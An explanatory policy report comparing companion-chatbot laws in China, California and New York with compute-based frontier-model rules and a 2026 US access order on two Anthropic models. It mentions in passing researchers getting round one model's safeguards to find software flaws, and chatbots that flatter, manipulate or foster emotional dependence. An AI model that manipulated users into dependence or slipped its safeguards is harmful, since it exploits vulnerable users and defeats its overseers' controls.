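# Regulating what AI products do to their users and regulating what AI models can do

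## The two kinds of rule and how they differ

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some rules concern what an AI product does to the people who use it, such as whether a chatbot fosters emotional dependence or mishandles talk of suicide. Others concern how capable an AI system is, how much computing power went into it and who may have it. There was a prominent case of each in summer 2026. In July the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance shut down the features of their AI assistants that let users create characters and chat with them. This coincided with new national rules on human-like AI, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their American developer, Anthropic, withdrew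 both from all users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

The Chinese rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026), however weak or strong the underlying model is. They are meant to curb emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. The American order concerned what users could do with Fable 5, not how the model treated them. Researchers had found a way round its safeguards that let a user discover flaws in software and perhaps exploit them.

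A product-effect rule applies because of what an AI product does, or is likely to do, to the person using it. A capability rule applies because of what a model can do, or because of a proxy for that, such as the amount of computing used to train it. An access control limits who may obtain or use a model, or the chips that run it. Governments usually adopt access controls out of concern about capability, but not always.

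### From the chip to the user

A chatbot on a phone comes at the end of a long chain that begins with specialised chips in data centres. Ownership of these chips is concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may hold between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. Export controls on chips apply at this first stage, before anyone has trained a model.

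In training, a developer runs the chips for weeks or months on very large amounts of text and other data. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model is the trained system, distinct from any product or service that a company builds on it. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models. Capability rules apply mainly during training and at release.

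A developer can keep a model on servers it controls and sell access, as Anthropic does, or it can release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The difference matters a great deal for enforcement because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the order arrived, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

A company makes a product by taking a model, its own or someone else's, and adding an interface, a memory of earlier conversations and standing instructions about how to behave. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI use such instructions and some retraining to create a lasting persona that expresses affection and remembers personal details. These apps are companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like, emotionally responsive relationship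 with a user over time, though each law has its own definition. Product-effect rules apply to the product, and the company responsible for it may never have trained a model.

At the end of the chain is the user, whose age or nationality can decide whether an access control applies.

### What triggers the duty, who bears it, when, and on what proof

California's governor signed one law of each kind within about two weeks in the autumn of 2025, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, and its *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models. The table compares both with the June 2026 order.

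| | SB 243 (product-effect rule) | SB 53 (capability rule) | US order of June 2026 (access control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | A general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations of training | A foreign national's access to either of two named models |
| Who bears it | The operator who offers the chatbot to users in California | The developer who trained the model or began to | The developer who supplies the models |
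| When it applies | Mostly during use; lawsuits after harm | From the start of training, chiefly before or at release | During use, with immediate effect |
| What must be proved | A violation and, in a private lawsuit, an injury that resulted from it | The amount of computing; no injury | Nothing in public |

The two kinds of rule differ less neatly in timing than the table suggests. Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content before its chatbot may engage with users. The law's other duties apply while people chat. For example, the operator must remind any user it knows is a minor, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. SB 53 mostly deals with possible future incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, but it also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident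 within 15 days of discovering it.

The two approaches differ more sharply in who must prove what. A user who sues under SB 243 has to show an "injury in fact" and connect it to the operator's violation. The European Union's AI Act puts the burden on the company instead. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may then argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains subject to the Act's stricter duties, even if nobody has shown that it harmed anyone.

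The June order required even less of the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June, but limited Mythos 5 to US organisations it chose. Restricting access by nationality also creates a practical task that the other kinds of rule do not. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

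*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) divides the field differently, into model-based and use-based rules, and prefers a trigger based on the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Its model-based rules are roughly the capability rules described here. Its use-based rules are a much wider class than product-effect rules, which protect the person in the conversation. Use-based rules also include duties on a bank or an employer whose AI makes decisions about other people. SB 53 also takes company size into account, placing its heaviest duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

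### Training compute and a worked example

A capability rule needs a trigger that a developer can check in advance, and legislators have mostly settled on training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. It is 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) for the stricter tier of the AI Act and 10^26 FLOP for SB 53. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but justify its use because it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

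For the usual kind of large language model the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

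Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a model with 8 billion parameters, and that the model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The figures are realistic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model from Meta's Llama family with exactly these values. The sum is:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is roughly 1/14 of the 10^25 threshold and 1/139 of the 10^26 threshold. More data would not close the gap quickly. Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B has the same number of parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still only about a sixth of the lower threshold.

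Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, a thousand H100s would train the 8-billion-parameter model in about 17 days and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 234 days.

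SB 53 and the AI Act's stricter tier therefore do not cover the model behind the companion app. Other parts of the AI Act still apply, because the model exceeds a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission ordinarily treats a model that generates language as a general-purpose AI model. The developer's duties then include having a copyright policy, publishing a summary of the training data and, unless an exemption for open-source models applies, providing technical documentation. These duties have little to do with a user's attachment to a chatbot, and they do not fall on the app company anyway. According to the Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

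A third would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in this case, and giving a model a different character takes far less. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, reports that retraining one of the smaller models to change its values took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 49 hours' work for a single modern chip. That is one two-thousandth of the third. Retraining can therefore make a companion warm, clinging or flattering with less computing than any threshold was meant to capture.

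An app's popularity doesn't affect whether it crosses a threshold either. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes, including a since-revoked US executive order with a 10^26 threshold, and finds that none ties a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers people. An app that grew to ten million users a night would be as far below the threshold as it was at launch.

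Companion laws may still cover an app built on a small model. SB 243 applies to a chatbot of any model size if it can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, and if the company offers it to people in California. If a shop used the same model only for customer service, the law would not apply. The AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a very large model poses systemic risk, even if every customer uses it to sort invoices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and reports that the largest was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to trigger that presumption.

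### Where the categories blur

Actual laws mix these types. An age check is an access control, since it decides who may use a product, but it usually serves the purpose of a product-effect rule. The GUARD Act, a US federal bill, would keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions, and Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) defends that kind of ban on the same grounds as keeping harmful medicines off the market. Even a law that excludes nobody can come to depend on age assurance, which is any method of checking or estimating a user's age. SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the meaning of "knows" may depend on a separate California law about age assurance. Manipulation is also hard to classify. A companion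 law treats it as something a product does to its user, but Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a tendency to deceive as a property that a model acquires in training and that users can seldom detect. If they are right, the time to test for it is before release, alongside hacking skill, and a law requiring such tests would be a capability rule. Both accounts may fit the same chatbot, which could have learned to flatter in training and then received instructions from an app company to keep people talking. Australia's online safety code also mixes the types. As Fraser and colleagues explain, it starts from the risk that a system will generate restricted material, such as content about self-harm, and requires age checks when that risk is high. The code also binds sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which distribute models trained by some people for use in products run by others.

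## China's rules for AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, together with the state planning commission, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July, as Alibaba and ByteDance closed their character features. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English.

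China has long limited technology that it considers addictive. It tightly restricts how long minors can play video games, and it requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). A 2023 regulation on generative AI mentioned addiction only vaguely. The new Measures are the first to apply this older approach to AI in any detail. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. It is unclear whether the second figure covers all the minors or only those who had used AI.

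### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that simulate a human's personality traits, way of thinking and style of communication, and provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are excluded, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A homework tutor that remembers a pupil's troubles and offers comfort every evening could therefore be covered, even if its maker calls it an educational service.

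Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, considers "sustained" the decisive word. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), from 南都N视频 (Southern Metropolis Daily), Zhang says that a tool breaks the rules if it quietly acquires an emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, similarly says in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), from 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), that long-term memory and an assigned character make users feel they are talking to a real person.

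The Measures do not mention foreign providers. Latham & Watkins thinks it unlikely that they extend to services run from abroad.

### What providers must do

Article 8 contains the main ban on emotional harm. A provider may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and harm their real relationships. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reproduces the Chinese wording, which puts all of this in one clause. The clause could ban flattery alone, or it could apply only when a user's real relationships suffer. A separate clause forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 adds that replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence may not be a goal of the service.

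Providers' duties in a crisis increase with the danger. At registration, they must ask users for their age and for details such as a guardian or emergency contact. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention of suicide or self-harm, or another threat to life, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user is suffering or has suffered a major financial loss, and it covers adults as well as children.

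Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative, even with a parent's permission. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, and must give anyone they misidentify a way to appeal. Guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

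For adults, the rules require reminders but no cut-off. The provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must repeat this with a pop-up or similar notice when it finds signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time. Experiments can test whether such reminders change behaviour. The rule on leaving is stricter. When a user asks to stop, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to hold the user back, for example by having a character plead for five more minutes.

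Users may copy and delete their chat histories. A provider generally needs a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from the user's chats.

### Filing, assessment and penalties

The Measures extend a filing system that already covered public AI services. The earlier regulation, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It does not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Singer and Sheehan describe how the regulator's standards committee, TC260, later set out exactly how companies should test training data and outputs for illegal content. None of these requirements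 depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

A companion provider must also assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. It must do this when it launches the service or adds a human-like feature, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins reads the launch requirement to mean that the provider must complete the assessment before launch. The assessment covers training data, how the provider handles users in crisis, users' ages and hours of use, protection for minors and the elderly, and complaints. Provincial offices review the reports each year and may inspect a company on site.

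The articles require a report but contain no requirement to wait for approval. In practice, however, app stores can make the assessment a condition of launch, because they must check a companion app's assessment and filings and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that violate the rules.

The fines are small. If another law already sets a penalty, that law applies. Otherwise, the authorities begin with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem, and may require the provider to suspend new registrations. A provider that refuses to comply, or whose case is serious, can be fined RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is RMB 100,000 to RMB 200,000, or at most about $30,000. The companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, together earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $69,000 a day, according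 to *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (Beijing Daily, 北京日报, 2026). The largest fine would be less than half a day's revenue for the two apps.

An order to stop the service is far more serious than the fines, and the authorities can issue one in the same cases. Removal from app stores would also cut a provider off from new users.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The regulator had published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered any product that simulated human personality and engaged in "emotional interaction". It did not require the interaction to be sustained, and it listed no exclusions. Singer and Sheehan noted at the time that nearly every public chatbot could fit that description.

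| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction of any length | Sustained emotional interaction only, with task-based services outside |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Clear mention of self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider assists and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
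| Elderly users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use and risk warnings |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on companies. Singer and Sheehan had called the consent rule for training data the most burdensome operating requirement, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. They correctly expected the regulator to soften it. For companions, the change may be smaller than it looks, because sensitive information under Chinese privacy law includes health information, and people tell companions a lot about their health.

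Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, pointed out that human takeover could make a crisis worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation that the user thought was private. The final text drops the takeover but keeps the alert to a relative or friend. It also lets an elderly widow talk to a simulation of her husband, which the draft would have prohibited.

The final text is stricter than the draft about minors' use of AI partners and relatives, but more relaxed about their use of other services from the age of 14. The draft already included the two-hour reminder and, as Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) records, the thresholds of 1 million and 100,000 users.

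### The shutdowns of summer 2026

In April and May, before the Measures took effect, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps and found sexualised preset characters and a teenage mode that users could skip with one tap. In late May a district cyberspace office in Hangzhou said it had made one of the apps, EchoMe, withdraw from app stores to fix the problems after the newspaper's report. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on 21 May to make changes.

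The large general-purpose assistants then withdrew their characters too. Tencent closed Yuanbao's custom characters on 30 June, according to 南都N视频. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that it would remove the app's custom characters on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Alibaba scheduled Qwen's human-like and user-created characters to close on 10 July and the rest on 15 July. The platforms called these characters "agents", but China Economic Review notes that they were distinct from the newer agents that shop or make bookings for a user.

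Doubao gave no regulatory reason in its notice, and there may also have been commercial reasons. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, who suggested that the companies also wanted to invest less in a business with limited prospects. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, because three competitors acted within about two weeks of each other, two of them on the day the Measures came into force.

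Many people lost AI companions they valued. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). The last published count of its characters, from May 2024, was over 8 million. One student told Sixth Tone that a character she used to talk to for more than five hours a day had pulled her out of self-doubt. Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a copy of her former boyfriend. She called it an addiction that made her cling to the past, but she was also grief-stricken when it ended. A woman whose boyfriend had died in a road accident in June felt she had lost him again when the shutdown notice arrived, four days after she finished an imitation of him with his cloned voice, according to *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek).

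These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to reporters, so they are weak evidence of how common such attachments are. They do show that suddenly withdrawing a companion can hurt the people a rule against dependence is meant to protect. The Measures require only advance notice before a service closes, or a prompt announcement if notice is impossible. Chen Yu, a doctoral researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also help users save memories, move their characters and mourn.

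Doubao was due to delete the old data on 15 October, and it let users transfer characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, before then. The two apps' servers are not connected, and users doubted that the characters would be the same. Doubao had not reopened the feature when Sixth Tone published its report in early September.

### Enforcement since July

Beijing Daily tested companion apps as the Measures took effect and found some of the same problems in the apps users had moved to. For dozens of characters, the notice that the user was talking to AI appeared in grey-white type that was almost invisible against the background. Xingye interrupted a conversation after about ten exchanges to announce a new secret file, which cost the equivalent of RMB 4 to open. When the reporter called Xingye's published number for complaints about harmful content, a recording said the line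 was suspended. Some widely used apps still did not require users to prove their identity, so minors could use them.

On 20 July the regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that one of the campaign's first targets was AI software with harmful characters and suggestive output. On 15 July a reporter had returned to Miaowu, one of the apps in the original investigation, and found identity checks but also sexualised characters, including one whose profile gave her age as 16.

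The regulator published ten recent enforcement cases on 15 September, in 网信中国's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Two concerned AI services. A Sichuan company had to take down a mini-program for chat and image generation because it had neither labelled AI-generated content nor met the assessment requirements. A Jiangsu company received a warning for passing users' questions to several other firms' models without an assessment. None of the ten cases cited the companion Measures. The regulator was therefore issuing penalties under the older filing system but had published no case under the new bans on dependence and manipulation, though two months is a short time for one to appear.

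### Surveillance and political content

To detect despair or dependence, a provider has to analyse what people write to their companions. The Measures require providers to protect privacy when they do this, and to use encryption and access controls. These protect conversations from outsiders and from the company's own staff, but the company's software must still be able to read them. The Measures also ban providers from passing chats to third parties unless other laws provide for it, an exception that could cover official requests.

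Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, defended graded intervention in comments to Xinhua (2026), saying that the AI gives a supportive reply to ordinary risks and alerts a designated contact only in serious cases. This is reasonable for a suicidal user with a trustworthy family, but it does less for a teenager whose distress comes from the guardian who would receive the alert. Some users may also stop confiding in a companion once they know it can alert their family. No published figures show how often providers raise such alerts or how many are mistaken.

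The Measures regulate political content as well as intimacy. The same article that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that incites subversion, violates "socialist core values" or promotes historical nihilism, the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's version. A companion could therefore break the rules by disputing official history, even if the user asked it to. Training data must also conform to socialist core values.

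This adds little for companies, because the 2023 regulation already required generative AI services to uphold the same values. The first article also lists national security and the public interest alongside users' rights, so the regulator has never presented user protection as its only aim. But combining these aims makes enforcement harder to interpret. Both AI cases in September referred to "content safety risks", which could cover a political remark or advice on self-harm.

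### Vague terms and the decision to withdraw

Zhang Linghan thinks the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures is that they set no clear point for intervention. No numerical standard shows when a chatbot has induced addiction, or when a user's mood requires a human to step in. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) make similar criticisms of the final text. They want a definition that combines a general description with examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They would also consider mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

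While the rules were still in draft, Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, proposed a test for emotional interaction that is more precise than the legal text. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, an exchange qualifies if it meets any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotion, the result affects its output, and its replies have a structured empathetic style. An ordinary assistant that notices a user's grief and softens its reply would arguably meet the first two. The word "sustained" in the final text would probably exclude such an assistant, if regulators can say how long an interaction must last to count.

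Officials have largely accepted that more detail is needed. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭 that the next step was to refine supervision and develop supporting standards. China has previously set general duties first and technical tests afterwards. The difficulty in July was that the Measures were about to take effect before the detailed standards had appeared, as 吕 (2026) observed in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*.

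The uncertainty mattered most to platforms with millions of user-created characters. Zhang Linghan says companies could not check each character for violations, so they shut the feature down to be safe. The analyst Tian Feng adds that the large assistants had easily passed the user thresholds and faced unlimited responsibility for reviewing what users created. Tian says regulators in Shanghai alone had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. Moving the remaining characters out of the main app was the cheapest way to comply.

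Users complained that this response was one-size-fits-all, and some suggested identity checks or a paid service instead. 吕 also points out that ByteDance moved the activity without changing it, since people could still create human-like characters in Maoxiang and in Coze, its tool for building agents. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told 科技日报 that the Measures add safeguards without slowing development. Huang expects them to force out low-quality and suggestive products in the short term and to help compliant ones later.

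The specialised apps provide some evidence for Huang's view. By mid-July MoMood required adults to register with their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and it limited minors to educational characters, such as those for practising English. EVE accepted only verified adults. Xingye offered minors fewer characters and shut them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., but still sold secrets to everyone else.

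## Companion chatbot laws in New York, California and Australia

In the United States, states have written the rules for companion chatbots because Congress has done little to regulate AI. New York and California acted first, in 2025, with laws that mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond when users mention suicide. In 2026 both states passed second laws that regulate the chatbot's design when the user is a child, including what it may remember and whether it may express affection. Both states also have separate laws for frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Australia instead extended its rules on harmful online content to chatbots.

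### New York's Article 47 and California's SB 243

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*.

New York and California define a companion chatbot differently. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot must have all three traits because the definition joins them with "and". A companion that remembered everything but never raised the user's feelings first would arguably fall outside the law. The California Legislature's SB 243 instead defines a companion by what it is capable of, so an operator cannot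 avoid the law by stopping the chatbot from raising feelings first.

The laws also exclude different systems. New York's law excludes those "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California's SB 243 excludes such systems only if they are used for nothing else. Fraser and colleagues conclude that SB 243 appears to cover OpenAI's ChatGPT and that New York's law may not. The difference matters because many of the gravest reported cases involved general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, not dedicated companion apps. California also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship.

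New York and California both require reminders every three hours, but New York requires them for all users and California only for known minors. In New York, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. In California, operators must tell adults this only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. They must always tell known minors, whose three-hour reminder also suggests a break.

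New York's Article 47 and California's SB 243 both require operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm before they can offer a companion chatbot. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such talk and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. California requires the operator to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide content, make similar referrals and publish the protocol. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of referrals they made. That number could be very large, since Fraser and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT alone handles more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. However, it won't show how many people called the hotline.

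Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have produced better data. According to Built In, legislators removed a requirement to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often an attempt or death followed. They also removed a requirement for independent audits and a ban on rewards that encourage children to use a chatbot more. Some child safety advocates, including a national association of paediatricians, withdrew their support as a result.

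Article 47 has no duties specific to minors. SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The two laws differ most in enforcement. Only New York's attorney general can sue under Article 47, for up to $15,000 a day, according to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. Only California's SB 243 lets victims sue for damages, although Fraser and colleagues describe both statutes as doing so. An injured user in California can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. SB 243 does not define what counts as one violation, so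 a court would have to decide whether a hundred missed reminders to the same teenager meant $1,000 or $100,000 in damages.

Notices are cheap, and Fraser and colleagues think they are worthwhile because they may help some users, but doubt that they can do much about dependence. People can know that a chatbot is not human and still respond to it emotionally, and some deliberately ignore this to enjoy the conversation more. If that is right, a law aimed at attachment has to address the features that produce it. California's legislature had already tried to do so in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, which the privacy organisation EPIC says contained more substantial limits. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion that could harm them.

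### California's 2026 package

Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One places a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters. The main chatbot bill, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill.

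SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that admits under-18s to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover four kinds of harm:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
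- unlawful discrimination

The operator must describe how it tested for each risk and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why it ran no tests of its own. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found. Because the operator does this assessment itself, the later audit is an important check on it.

The law also sets defaults for every child's account. A session may last at most one hour, and a child may spend at most two hours a day with all of one operator's companions. Push notifications are off, as is persistent memory (the use of earlier conversations in later ones). Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then switch to another's.

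Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or human, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Flattery is included only when it is excessive and disproportionate to the context. Several of these restrictions resemble the Chinese ban on inducing dependence, but they cover particular behaviours that a tester could look for in a transcript.

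Under the enacted text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of the following: notify a linked parent, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Some accounts make the rule sound stricter. Lecher, for example, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The Chinese rules have no obvious equivalent of the exception for serious danger. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

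SB 1119 requires independent audits, which the legislature had cut from SB 243. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and further audits follow every two years. Operators with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, while large companies with general-purpose assistants must comply. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but the public sees only a high-level summary. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect.

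Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million. China's largest fine roughly equals the maximum for an intentional violation affecting two children. A harmed child or a parent can also sue, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. They can recover only actual damages, without SB 243's $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

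SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and does not delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminder appears to lapse at the start of 2027, six months before the new protections for children begin on 1 July.

Business groups had opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that its duties were prescriptive and burdensome, the trade group TechNet that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network that it would be costly for startups. The final law removes much of the overlap and postpones the audits for smaller companies, but keeps most of the detailed duties.

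### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about nine weeks to prepare. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that an operator may not provide to a minor. It does not require a risk assessment or audit.

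Eight of the twelve features concern simulated companionship or deception. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or feels emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the child, or present anything as its own opinion. It may not flatter, ask about feelings beyond what the child has raised, or use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. It may not deceive minors about being a machine. The attorney general can add further features by regulation. The other four cover content that promotes self-harm or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and sexually explicit material.

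The law covers far more products than Article 47 does. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes nearly every chatbot. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a homework assistant that will also discuss a break-up is covered.

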